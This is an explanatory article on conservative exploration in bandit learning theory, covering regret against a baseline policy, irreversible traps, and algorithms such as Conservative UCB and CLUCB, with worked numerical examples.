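# Conservative exploration: learning without falling far below a trusted baseline policy

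## Regret, baseline policies and irreversible mistakes

Conservative exploration is a problem in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a program can learn from experience. A learner acts repeatedly in an unknown environment. It starts with a baseline policy, a trusted way of acting that may not be the best one. The learner may experiment to find a better policy, as long as its total reward never drops far below what the baseline would have earned by then.

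*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) named the problem and illustrated it with a fictional company that earns a little money from every click on its website. Its engineers have tuned the page over many years, but the manager suspects that some other content would earn a good deal more. Algorithms exist that find the best option, but they experiment wildly at first, and the company needs cash and can never afford to lose more than 10% of its present revenue. The manager seems to be stuck, because an algorithm cannot find out which content earns more without exploring.

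How stuck the manager really is depends on how one scores a learner. The usual score is regret.

### Bandits and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The learner chooses among K actions, called arms. Each arm gives random rewards with a fixed, unknown mean between 0 and 1. In every round the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the study of such problems to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, who had clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must choose one of several treatments for the next patient. Choosing adverts and web pages has the same structure. In all these cases the learner can only learn about an arm by playing it, so learning about worse arms means giving up reward.

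Regret is a comparator's cumulative reward minus the learner's. The default comparator is the best policy, which in a bandit plays the arm with the highest mean in every round. An arm's gap, Δ, is the highest mean minus that arm's mean. Each play of an arm adds its gap to the expected regret, so the expected regret is the sum over all arms of the gap times the expected number of plays.

Wu and colleagues used five arms in their simulations. The baseline, or default arm, has mean 0.5, one alternative has mean 0.6, and the other three have mean 0.4. Over 1,000 rounds, the best policy earns 600 in expectation. A learner that divides its rounds evenly among the arms earns 460, so its regret is 140. A learner that always plays the default arm earns 500, so its regret is 100, which is the baseline gap of 0.1 multiplied by 1,000.

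Both of these learners go on losing at a constant rate for ever, so after a million rounds their regrets are 140,000 and 100,000. A learner that is learning should lose less and less per round, so its regret should be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. If regret grows like √T, for instance, four times as many rounds bring only twice the regret, and the average loss per round halves. Wu and colleagues treat sublinear regret as the minimum, and say that an agent without it is failing to learn.

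### Learning by trying everything

Optimistic algorithms achieve sublinear regret in any bandit of this kind. They act as if the true environment were the most favourable one that remains plausible given the data so far. UCB ("upper confidence bound") gives each arm a score, which is its average reward to date plus a margin for uncertainty, and plays the arm with the highest score. In one version for rewards between 0 and 1, the margin is √(3 ln t / 2n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the learner has played that arm. An arm with few plays has a wide margin, so the learner soon tries it. The learner then either discovers a good arm or sees the arm's score drop below the others as its average falls and its margin shrinks. UCB never abandons an arm permanently, because ln t keeps growing and raises the score of a neglected arm until the learner tries it again.

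Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that an arm with gap Δ contributes at most (6/Δ) ln T + 3 to the expected regret of that version of UCB. For the five arms above and a million rounds, these bounds add up to about 2,100, compared with a regret of 100,000 for staying with the default.

The bound grows without limit as the gap shrinks to zero, but an arm with a tiny gap can't do much harm, because playing it in every round adds only ΔT to the regret. The worst case is where these two limits are equal, at gaps of about √(K ln T / T), which gives a regret of order √(KT ln T). *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) quotes a version with explicit constants from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook, 8√(KT ln T) plus three times the sum of the gaps. No algorithm can guarantee a regret of lower order than √(KT), and MOSS, a modification of UCB, removes the logarithm, so √(KT) is the usual shorthand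 for the regret of learning in a bandit without knowing the gaps.

Any learner that does well on every bandit with yes-or-no rewards must keep going back to bad arms, as UCB does. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that it must play each inferior arm a number of times that grows with ln T. If the best arm gives a reward 60% of the time, an arm that gives one 40% of the time needs about 12 ln T plays in the long run, or about 170 in a million rounds. The learner gives up some reward to find out that an arm is bad, and then keeps giving up a little more to rule out that the arm was merely unlucky.

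None of this protects the website's manager, because a bound on total regret doesn't limit when the losses occur, and an optimistic algorithm takes many of them early. UCB starts by playing every arm once. If the list included a thousand worthless alternatives, the company would earn almost nothing for a thousand rounds without violating the bound.

### When actions have lasting effects

In a bandit, the learner can choose from the same arms in every round, whatever it did before. A Markov decision process (MDP) does not guarantee this. It has a set of states, and a bandit is an MDP with only one state. In each step, the learner observes the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves at random to a next state. The reward and the transition probabilities depend on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one action for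 each state.

Regret carries over to MDPs, where it can be defined strictly or leniently, but only the strict definition is useful for irreversible mistakes. The strict definition compares the learner with a comparator that runs separately from the same starting state. If the learner drives off a cliff in step 10, the comparator is still on the road in step 11, and every reward it collects from then on adds to the learner's regret. The lenient definition compares the learner at each step with the best any policy could do from the learner's current state. As Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an agent at the bottom of the cliff then counts as acting optimally, because no policy would do any better there.

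A trap is a state, or a set of states, from which the learner can never again reach good reward. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines traps in terms of regret, which must grow linearly once the learner has entered one. Examples include a destroyed spacecraft and a dead patient.

If traps are possible and the learner has no information about where they are, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The proof uses an example with two doors that lead to separate rooms, usually called "heaven" and "hell". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the example to Marcus Hutter's 2005 work, and it has since become standard.

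A learner must choose between a left door and a right door, each leading to a room with no exit. One room gives reward 1 at every step forever, and the other always gives reward 0. The good room is on the left in environment A and on the right in environment B. Nothing the learner can observe before choosing differs between A and B, so any algorithm opens the left door with the same probability p in both environments.

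We count reward over the T steps after the door opens. The best policy earns T in either environment. The learner's expected reward is pT in A and (1 − p)T in B, so its expected regret is (1 − p)T in A and pT in B. These regrets add up to T for any p, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. That is at least 500 over 1,000 steps and at least 500,000 over a million.

Randomising the choice doesn't help. A learner that always goes left has no regret in A and a regret of T in B, while one that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of T/2 in each. A better algorithm for the later steps doesn't help either, because the learner has nothing left to decide once the door has shut. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, add that the learner may even know the whole structure of the problem. If it knows everything except which door is which,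 and both answers are equally likely, no algorithm has an expected regret below T/2.

The problem goes away if the learner can walk back out and choose again at every step. The two doors are then a two-armed bandit. The learner opens one, sees a 0 or a 1, and knows the reward behind both, so its total regret is never more than 1. It still starts out knowing just as little, so the damage in the original problem comes from the missing exit.

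Most of the theory deals with this by assuming that the agent can always recover. The strongest assumption is that the MDP is ergodic, meaning here that every policy keeps returning to every state. A weaker one is that the MDP is "communicating", meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Alternatively, the agent may act in episodes and return to the start after each. Osband and Van Roy note that without resets, some such condition is necessary for sublinear regret. Even when recovery is possible, slower recovery raises the lower bound on worst-case regret. With S states, A actions and a diameter d (roughly, the time the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect), that bound is of order √(SAdT). A trap is the extreme case, where recovery is impossible.

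The trouble with these assumptions is that they lead to algorithms that try everything, which is a sound strategy when every mistake is recoverable. Kosoy observes that in an environment with traps, such algorithms, which have built-in phases of random exploration, will eventually enter every trap they come across. Cohen and colleagues proved something similar about a very general class of learners, those guaranteed to eventually act optimally, from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. They assume that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward for ever. Under that condition, for any given event, such a learner will with probability 1 either bring the event about or reach a point after which it never again has a real chance to. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or, as they put it, "incapacitated".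 In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object on practical grounds that nobody wants a surgical robot to try all possible behaviours.

### Changing the comparator

The two-door proof measures the learner against a comparator that opens the left door in A and the right door in B, which no learner can do without inside information. A natural response is to choose a comparator that doesn't do this either, and the baseline policy is the obvious candidate. The learner's regret to the baseline is then the baseline's cumulative reward minus the learner's.

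In the five-arm example, the baseline earns 500 over 1,000 rounds. The learner that splits its rounds evenly earns 460, so its regret is 40 relative to the baseline and 140 relative to the best arm. Regret relative to the baseline can also be negative. A learner that spends 200 rounds on the three bad arms and 800 on the best arm earns 560, so its regret is -60 relative to the baseline and 40 relative to the best arm.

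One learner has no regret to the baseline at all, and it is a very simple one: it copies. In every step it acts as the baseline policy would act in the same situation. Its states and rewards then follow exactly the same probabilities as the baseline's, so its expected regret to the baseline is zero after any number of steps. The argument uses no assumption about the environment. It holds in bandits, in ergodic MDPs and in MDPs full of traps. It holds for the two doors as well: if the baseline goes left, the copier goes left, and the two of them do equally well in A and equally badly in B. (Whether that deserves to count as a solution to the problem of traps is another question, and the fate of the pair in B is a reason to be careful about it.)

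The copier also learns nothing, and its regret against the best policy grows by the baseline gap in every round. In the example, it keeps the website's current page forever and never tests the better one, so its regret is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 100,000 after a million.

One learner never falls below the baseline but has linear regret against the best policy, while UCB has near-optimal regret against the best policy in a bandit but no protection against ruinous early losses. Wu and colleagues point out that their manager's demand is equivalent to a limit on regret relative to the default arm. The manager needs to know how much of the possible improvement a learner can still achieve while keeping that regret small.

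## What it means never to fall far below the baseline

Wu and colleagues formalize the manager's 10% rule by comparing what the learner has earned up to round t with what the default arm would have earned in the same t rounds. Their conservative constraint requires the learner's total to be at least (1 − α) times the default arm's total after every round. The fraction α, called the conservative level, is 0.1 for the manager, and a smaller α makes the constraint stricter.

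### The budget

The budget is the learner's cumulative reward minus the minimum the constraint allows. When rewards are random, Wu and colleagues count the mean reward of each arm played instead of the reward received. If μ0 is the baseline's mean reward, the budget after t rounds is the sum of the means of the arms played so far, minus (1 − α)μ0t. The learner satisfies the constraint as long as its budget never goes negative.

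In the five-arm example the baseline's mean is 0.5. With α = 0.1, the learner must average at least 0.45 per round. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget, and a round that earns nothing subtracts 0.45, so nine baseline rounds offset one such failure. After those ten rounds the learner has earned 4.5, the baseline would have earned 5, and the budget is back at zero.

The number of baseline rounds needed to offset one worthless round depends only on α. It is (1 − α)/α, which is 99 at α = 0.01 and 1 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1, a company with 1,000 worthless alternatives needs 10,000 rounds to try each of them once, and it shows the default page in 9,000 of those rounds. UCB would have tried all 1,000 in a row.

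Most experiments cost less than that. An arm with mean 0.4 takes 0.05 from the budget, so a single baseline round pays for it. An arm with mean 0.47 is worse than the baseline but still adds 0.02 each time. The best arm, at 0.6, adds 0.15, which is three times what the baseline adds, so a learner that has found it can afford experiments much more often. The hard part is the beginning, when the budget is zero and the baseline is the only arm that the learner knows to be safe. (An actual algorithm doesn't know the other means either, so it has to estimate its own budget.)

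The baseline's reward can vary from round to round. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the constraint to a company whose existing strategy picks a different action, with a different expected reward, for each situation. Suppose the baseline earns 0.8 from a regular customer and 0.2 from a casual visitor. At α = 0.1, nine baseline rounds with regular customers add 0.72 to the budget. That is enough for one round that earns nothing from a regular customer, or four that earn nothing from casual visitors. A constraint on totals therefore lets the learner build up its budget with one group of people and use it to experiment on another.

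### How much loss the constraint permits

The constraint is looser than the word "conservative" suggests. It allows regret to the baseline of up to αμ0t, which grows linearly with t. In the example, the limit is 50 after 1,000 rounds and 50,000 after a million. A learner that earns 0.05 less than the baseline in every round satisfies the constraint, even though it never learns and does worse than copying the baseline. Because the constraint only limits losses, the reason to learn has to come from the other half of the problem, which is to keep regret against the best policy low as well.

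One might prefer to cap the total loss at a fixed amount, say 5, however long the learner runs. For a run of n rounds with μ0 = 0.5, this requires α = 10/n, which is 0.01 for a thousand rounds and 0.00001 for a million. Wu and colleagues describe the problem as "trivially hard" when α shrinks this quickly, because the exploration budget stays constant while a good learner has to keep going back to inferior arms as the run gets longer.

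### Ten per cent of what?

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves regret unchanged, because regret depends only on differences between rewards, but it does change the conservative constraint. Suppose the website costs 0.4 per round to run, whichever page it shows. The baseline's revenue is 0.5, so its profit is 0.1. If the manager applies the 10% rule to revenue, the learner may lose 0.05 per round, which is half the profit. If the manager applies it to profit, the learner may lose 0.01.

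Counting in profit also changes how many baseline rounds the learner needs to offset an experiment, even though the website and its visitors are the same. A baseline round adds 0.01 to the budget. A round without a click earns −0.4 where the constraint requires 0.09, so it subtracts 0.49, and the learner needs 49 baseline rounds to offset it instead of nine.

The fraction does not give a usable constraint when the baseline's profit is zero or negative. If the fixed costs are 0.5, the baseline's profit is zero, and so is the permitted loss. If they are 0.6, the baseline's profit is −0.1. Ninety per cent of that is −0.09, which is higher than −0.1, so the baseline policy would itself break the constraint in the first round. This is why papers that use the fraction assume a baseline with positive reward.

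Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, avoid the difficulty by allowing a fixed loss per round instead of a fractional one. The user picks a threshold b below b0, a known lower limit on the baseline's expected reward. Both numbers may be negative. The permitted loss, b0 − b, stays the same if all rewards and the threshold shift together. But the user must decide how much loss is tolerable in units of reward. For revenue, where zero has an obvious meaning, a percentage is easier to agree on.

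### Expected rewards and received rewards

The budget counts each play at its arm's mean, so luck doesn't affect it directly. Luck can still affect the learner's choices, because a run of high rewards can make a bad arm look safe. Wu and colleagues therefore guarantee the constraint with high probability, meaning that the budget stays non-negative in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. If a hundred companies ran the algorithm with δ = 0.01, we would expect at most one to ever break the constraint.

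A weaker version requires only that the learner's expected cumulative reward stay above the limit, so good runs can make up for disastrous ones. Suppose a learner chooses at random, before it starts, to play the baseline forever with probability 0.9 or an arm that yields no reward forever with probability 0.1. Its expected reward is 0.45 per round, so at α = 0.1 it satisfies the constraint in expectation at all times, yet one company in ten never earns anything. This version suits someone who runs many separate learners and pools the proceeds, but not the manager, who has only one company.

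A learner with the high-probability guarantee needs only a small adjustment to satisfy the constraint in expectation as well. Wu and colleagues assume that runs where the guarantee fails earn nothing, and offset this loss in the other runs by using a slightly stricter conservative level, (α − δ)/(1 − δ). With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, that is about 0.099.

Neither version constrains what the company actually receives. Suppose the arm with mean 0.6 pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, while the baseline pays a steady 0.5. After nine baseline rounds, the learner plays the better arm twice. Its budget, calculated from the means, rises from 0.45 to 0.75. But there is a 16% chance that both rounds pay nothing, which leaves the company with 4.5 after eleven rounds when it needs 4.95 to pay its bills.

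Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, put the constraint on the rewards actually received and require it to hold with certainty. Their examples are a start-up in debt, which cannot risk missing its basic earnings, and an asset manager who has promised a return. They argue that allowing a tiny failure probability δ is not a good substitute for certainty, because the regret bounds of the earlier algorithms increase with ln(1/δ).

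The learner can be certain of satisfying the constraint because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no round can return less than 0. It experiments only if it would still satisfy the constraint after a reward of 0. With a baseline of 0.5 and α = 0.1, it must play nine baseline rounds before its first experiment. If that experiment returns 0, it needs nine more before the next one. If it returns 1, the budget rises from 0.45 to 1, and the learner can experiment again immediately.

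The guarantee also requires a baseline with a dependable reward. Du and colleagues assume that the default arm gives a known, constant, positive reward, though they add that a known range with a positive lower end would also work. If the baseline's reward were random and sometimes zero, a learner could break the constraint in round one by playing the baseline. As it stands, this version would suit an investor whose default is a bank deposit, but not the website's manager, whose clicks are random.

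### When the accounts have to balance

A company with patient creditors might accept early losses if its final total is high enough. The constraint then applies only to the total after the last round. Over 1,000 rounds at α = 0.1, the learner could earn nothing for the first 100 rounds and play the baseline for the remaining 900. It would finish with 450, which is 90% of the baseline's 500.

Wu and colleagues simulated one such algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, which controls only the final total. It had low regret because it could explore early, but it violated the constraint in the early rounds. A company that needs cash every day could not use it, for the same reason it could not use UCB.

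Between these extremes, one can check the total at fixed checkpoints, such as the end of each quarter. A learner that knows the dates can take losses early and make up for them with later baseline rounds. Before each experiment, it checks whether it could still meet the next checkpoint by playing the baseline from then on. With a checkpoint every 100 rounds, it can start with an empty budget, take ten rounds that earn nothing, and play the baseline for the other 90. The original constraint also allows ten such losses in 100 rounds, but only one at a time, each after nine baseline rounds.

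Longer intervals between checks give the learner more freedom to explore but allow deeper losses before the next check. A learner that doesn't know when the checks will come loses this freedom, because any round could be a checkpoint and it has to satisfy the constraint in all of them.

### Every round on its own

Some applications need a constraint on each round rather than on total reward. In a clinical trial, each round is a different patient, and nine patients doing well on the standard treatment doesn't make it acceptable to give the tenth a useless one. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require that in every round the chosen action's expected reward be at least 1 − α times that of the baseline's action. They also mention recommender systems, where one terrible suggestion can put a user off the whole service, and *Multi-Agent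 Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) uses the same example for a network of learners.

A learner that satisfies the stage-wise constraint also satisfies the cumulative one, because if every round is worth at least 0.45, then t rounds are worth at least 0.45t. The reverse is false. The nine-to-one example satisfies the cumulative constraint but violates the stage-wise one, because its tenth round is worth nothing. Under the stage-wise constraint, a surplus from one round can't make up for a shortfall in a later one, so even after a thousand rounds on the best arm, the learner still can't play an arm with mean 0.4. Khezeli and Bitar, who introduced this kind of constraint, use "exploration budget" to mean the permitted loss b0 − b in one round, which can't be carried over to the next.

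In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, this requirement seems to prevent learning. The learner may play an untried arm only if it knows that the arm's mean is at least 0.45, but it can't know that without playing the arm. If it knows nothing else about the arms, it has to stay with the baseline forever.

There are two solutions, and both explore a little in every round. The first is to randomise and apply the constraint to the expected reward of the random choice. If the learner plays an untried arm with probability 0.1 and the baseline otherwise, its expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, even if the new arm is worthless. The nine-to-one ratio now applies to probabilities, and the learner can start exploring in the first round without saving anything. Internet companies already do something close to this when they test a new page on a tenth of their traffic.

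Randomising still leaves somebody with the worthless page. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) uses such mixtures to keep an expected cost below a limit, and states that a single sampled action may exceed that limit. Its constraint does rule out the trick with regular and casual customers, because each situation has to meet the limit separately. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) defends the move to expectations by arguing that high-probability constraints often produce overly cautious strategies with lower reward.

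The other way out is to blend the actions themselves. This requires a linear bandit, in which an action is a list of d numbers, such as the amounts of d drugs in a treatment, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. Here a learner can alter the baseline treatment slightly for every patient. Moradipari and colleagues let it play (1 − ρ) times the baseline action plus ρ times a random vector of length 1. If the vector of weights has length at most S, the random part can contribute no less than −ρS. With a constant baseline reward r, the blend is safe when

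(1 − ρ)r − ρS ≥ (1 − α)r, that is, when ρ ≤ αr/(S + r).

For r = 0.5, S = 1 and α = 0.1, the limit on ρ is 1/30, so the learner may change the treatment by at most about 3%.

Small changes are enough because the reward is linear. Each blend gives a noisy reading of the unknown weights, which also determine the reward of every other action, including those far from the baseline. More readings narrow the range of plausible weights. The learner keeps a list of actions that would satisfy the constraint under all the weights that remain plausible, and plays from that list once it has explored enough in every direction. It can therefore judge an action safe before trying it, which would be impossible if the arms were unrelated.

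Moradipari and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their learner plays these cautious blends in a number of rounds that grows only with log T. But the bound on that number also grows with 1/α⁴, so halving α multiplies it by sixteen. The learner's total regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, the same as for the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. In one simulation with α = 0.2, the baseline's expected reward was 0.5 and the limit was 0.4. The learner's expected reward started at around 0.475, never went below the limit, and rose as its estimates improved.

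Lin and Moothedath (2026) try to shorten the cautious phase by learning many related tasks at once in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*. The constraint applies to every task in every round, so good results on one task can't make up for a shortfall on another. The weights of all tasks depend on a small number of common features, which the learner finds by pooling data across tasks. In the first phase, each task blends its baseline action with a random vector. After that, the learner plays the actions that look best on its estimates. The number of samples each task needs then depends mainly on the number of common features, and only logarithmically on the full dimension d. The learner kept to the constraint in experiments on artificial data and film ratings. The proofs assume that actions look like independent random draws throughout, which Lin and Moothedath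 concede is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner chooses actions deliberately.

A stage-wise constraint on expected reward limits how bad a treatment is on average, but an individual patient can react far worse than the average. Moradipari and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they write that experimenting under their constraint "does not cause harm to any single patient's health".

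*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) addresses this problem when stronger actions also have less predictable effects, as with the dose of a drug. It requires the actual harm in each round to stay below a limit with a chosen probability. Suppose a full dose causes toxicity that is normally distributed across patients, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both numbers shrink in proportion to the dose, and the limit is 0.5. A rule about averages permits half a dose, at which half the patients exceed the limit. The paper's formula permits about 0.22 of a full dose, which keeps each patient below the limit with a probability of at least 95%.

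## Bandit algorithms that earn the right to explore

A learner under the cumulative constraint can't compute its budget directly, because the budget depends on the true means of arms it has hardly played. Wu and colleagues give two algorithms for ordinary bandits that handle this differently. Both are given the baseline's mean reward μ0, which a company would know after years of running the same page. With a small change, the learner can estimate μ0 as it runs.

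### Saving up first

The simpler algorithm, BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until its budget covers the most that UCB could lose over the whole run. After that it runs UCB and never checks the budget again.

Let R be an upper limit on UCB's regret over T rounds that holds with probability 1 − δ. Each baseline round adds αμ0 to the budget, so the saving phase lasts about R/(αμ0) rounds. With K alternatives to the baseline, R is of order √(KT), times the square root of a logarithmic factor. The five-arm example has four alternatives, and αμ0 is 0.05 at α = 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, √(KT) is 200, which alone would require 4,000 rounds of saving. Even with the unstated constant in R set to 1, the logarithmic factor for δ = 1/10,000 raises R to about 680. The saving phase would then take about 13,500 rounds, which is longer than the run, so the algorithm would never try an alternative.

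While it saves, the learner's regret grows by the baseline gap Δ0 in every round. Unless that gap is small, the total regret is of order R/(αμ0), which is UCB's own regret multiplied by 20 in the example. A longer run doesn't dilute this factor. If the run is 100 times as long, R is ten times as large, and the learner has to save for ten times as many rounds. (Later work found that a much shorter saving phase is enough, so the multiplication belongs to this analysis and not to the idea of saving first.)

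### Conservative UCB, round by round

Conservative UCB explores as soon as its budget allows. In each round it computes upper and lower confidence bounds for every alternative arm by adding a margin to the arm's average reward and subtracting the same margin from it. In the simplest version, the margin is √(2 ln(Kn³/δ)/n) after n plays of the arm. Mean rewards can't be negative, so the lower bound is never less than 0. The algorithm then picks out the arm with the highest upper bound, which is the arm UCB would play.

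Before playing that arm, it calculates the lowest its budget could be afterwards. It counts every past baseline round at μ0, every past play of another arm at that arm's current lower bound, and the proposed play at its own lower bound. It then subtracts (1 − α)μ0t, the minimum the constraint requires after t rounds, from this sum. If the result is zero or more, it plays the proposed arm; otherwise it plays the baseline.

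With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first twenty rounds go like this:

| Round | Counted so far | Lower bound of proposed arm | Required total | Budget if played | Arm played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | baseline |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.40 | baseline |
| 9 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.05 | −0.05 | baseline |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.50 | 0 | proposed arm |
| 11 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.95 | −0.45 | baseline |
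| 20 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.00 | 0 | proposed arm |

The reward from round 10 does not affect round 11. With K = 4 and δ = 1/10,000, the margin after one play is 4.6, so even a reward of 1 leaves the lower bound at 0. The learner keeps running one experiment every ten rounds until some arm has a lower bound above zero. For an arm whose average settles at 0.6, that takes 142 plays. Wu and colleagues also give a more complicated margin that is narrower in practice and reduces this to 48 plays.

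From then on the budget recovers quickly, because the learner revalues all its past plays of the arm at the new lower bound. After 150 plays with an average reward of 0.6, the narrower margin gives a lower bound of about 0.26. The learner now counts those 150 plays as 39 units of reward instead of zero, which adds as much to its budget as 780 baseline rounds would.

The constraint holds because the algorithm calculates its budget pessimistically. It plays a proposed arm only if the calculated budget would stay at or above zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean lies within its margin in every round, and the true budget is then at least as large as the calculated one.

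### Why the penalty is additive

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Conservative UCB is of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ0),

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the constraint. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the example gives 200 + 80 = 280 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 4,000 for BudgetFirst. For a million rounds it gives 2,000 + 80, compared with 40,000.

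The proof has to show that the learner eventually stops returning to the baseline. It starts by bounding how often the learner plays an inferior arm. As long as the margins are right, UCB proposes such an arm only while twice its margin is at least its gap Δ, so the learner plays that arm at most 4L/Δ² + 1 times.

The rest of the proof concerns the last round in which the learner plays the baseline. Suppose it has played the baseline N times before then, adding αμ0N to the budget. The learner plays the baseline again only because the calculated budget still looks too small for the proposed arm, so αμ0N must be less than the total that experiments have taken from that budget so far, plus at most 1. Any upper bound on what experiments can take therefore gives an upper bound on N.

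After n plays, an arm with mean μ has used at most n((1 − α)μ0 − μ) + √(Ln) of the margin built up in baseline rounds. The first term is the real loss, which is negative for a good arm, and the second is the allowance for uncertainty. For the arm with mean 0.6 and L = 18, which is about right for 10,000 rounds, the bound is √(18n) − 0.15n. It peaks at 30 after 200 plays and falls back to zero after 800, because the real gains grow in proportion to n and the uncertainty only with √n. Covering the peak requires 600 baseline rounds.

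An arm with mean 0.4 takes 0.05n + √(18n) from the budget over n plays, which keeps growing with n. But UCB stops proposing this arm after about 1,800 plays, when it has taken 270, of which 90 is real losses and 180 is for uncertainty. Neither ceiling depends on the length of the run, except through L. So N has a ceiling too, and so does the regret from baseline rounds, which is N times Δ0.

The resulting guarantee is weak for short runs. With δ = 1/T, the explicit version of the regret bound is about 6,500 for the five arms over 10,000 rounds, while a learner that always plays the baseline has a regret of only 1,000. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 8,400, compared with 100,000 for always playing the baseline. About 7,000 of the 8,400 comes from the constraint.

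### The simulation

Wu and colleagues simulated the 10,000-round case, which is useful because the bound is so uninformative there. They used the same five arms to compare Conservative UCB with BudgetFirst, ordinary UCB and Unbalanced MOSS, averaging about 4,000 repetitions for each point on their curves. They varied α between 0 and 1 over 10,000 rounds and, in a separate set of runs, varied the number of rounds with α fixed at 0.1.

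Conservative UCB's regret rose as α approached zero. At α = 0.1, its average regret per round was well above UCB's in short runs but close to it in long ones. A second version, which had to estimate μ0, did only slightly worse. At α = 1, where the constraint has no effect, the version given μ0 still did better, because knowing one arm's mean helps even an unconstrained learner. The large reserve that BudgetFirst must build before it can start exploring hurt its performance.

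Unbalanced MOSS had very low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds. It takes a regret target for each arm as input. The settings that Wu and colleagues chose give targets of about 143 against the baseline and 280 against each alternative, up to constant factors, at α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds. The gap between Conservative UCB and the two algorithms that don't enforce the constraint, Unbalanced MOSS and UCB, is the extra regret the manager accepts for safety in every round.

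### Rewards without fixed means

So far every arm has had a fixed mean, which the learner can estimate. But visitors' tastes may change, and competitors may respond to what the company does. The adversarial bandit covers these cases by assuming only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. An opponent who knows the learner's algorithm may choose the rewards, so the learner must randomise its choices. Regret is then the difference between the highest total reward of any single arm and the learner's total.

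Wu and colleagues adapt their method to this setting by keeping the baseline's reward fixed at a known μ0. Because the arms have no mean rewards to estimate, the learner adds up the rewards it has received and applies the same test as the method of Du and colleagues. It experiments only if a reward of 0 would still satisfy the constraint, so the constraint holds with certainty. When the learner experiments, a standard adversarial algorithm chooses the arm.

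The penalty is larger, however. Suppose the standard algorithm's regret after t rounds is at most C√t. The loss that the constraint permits, αμ0t, exceeds C√t after about (C/(αμ0))² rounds, and the learner no longer needs the baseline after that. The analysis allows for a loss of up to 1 in each earlier round, so the penalty grows with 1/(αμ0)², and halving α quadruples it. In the example, this factor is 400, compared with 1/(αμ0) = 20 for the ordinary bandit.

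When mean rewards are fixed, a better bound is possible because a learner needs many baseline rounds only if the baseline gap is small, and then each of those rounds adds little regret. An adversary's rewards have no stable gap, so this argument doesn't apply. Wu and colleagues left open whether the extra factor comes from their algorithm, from a loose analysis or from the problem itself.

The question still appears to be open. Recent work on protecting a baseline against an adversary has changed the constraint instead. According to *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), Müller and colleagues (2025) kept expected regret relative to the baseline constant, while regret against the best arm grew at close to the usual √T rate. *Three Worlds* allows expected loss relative to the baseline to grow logarithmically.

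Both limits are much tighter than a fixed percentage of the baseline's reward, but they are achievable because the baseline is of a different kind. Müller and colleagues assume that the baseline policy plays every arm with some positive probability, and *Three Worlds* relies on the same property. A learner that copies such a baseline collects data about every arm without falling behind it at all. In the problem that Wu and colleagues pose, the baseline is one arm with a known reward and the learner learns nothing by playing it, so these results don't settle their question.

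### Linear bandits and one set of weights

Conservative UCB learns about each arm separately, which is impractical for a company with thousands of adverts and a different customer in every round. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* extends the method to linear bandits, where one set of unknown weights determines the reward of every action. Each action has d numbers that describe it, called features, which may depend on the customer as well as the advert.

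The paper's algorithm, CLUCB ("conservative linear UCB"), estimates the weights by least squares, with a small correction that keeps the estimate stable when there is little data. It surrounds the estimate with a confidence set of all the weights that remain plausible. This set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions the learner has tried often and wide in the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true weights in every round.

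CLUCB finds the action with the highest reward under any weights in the set. Then it adds up the features of its past experiments and the proposed action, and finds the lowest total reward that any weights in the set give this sum. It plays the action if that total, plus the known rewards from baseline rounds, satisfies the constraint, and otherwise plays the baseline's action.

Applying the same weights to the whole sum makes the test less pessimistic than finding a lower bound for each play separately. Suppose there are two features, and the only plausible weights are (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3). The learner has played one action with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 1). Each might be worth only 0.3, so the separate lower bounds add up to 0.6. But under either set of weights, one action is worth 0.3 and the other 0.7, so together they are worth 1.

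The regret bound is again the regret of the unconstrained linear algorithm, of order d√T up to logarithms, plus a penalty. The penalty is constant in T because the learner plays the baseline only a finite number of times. The proof again uses the last baseline round. If r is the baseline's lowest reward in any round and Δ is its smallest gap, the number of baseline rounds is of order d²/(αr(αr + Δ)), up to a logarithmic factor that doesn't involve T.

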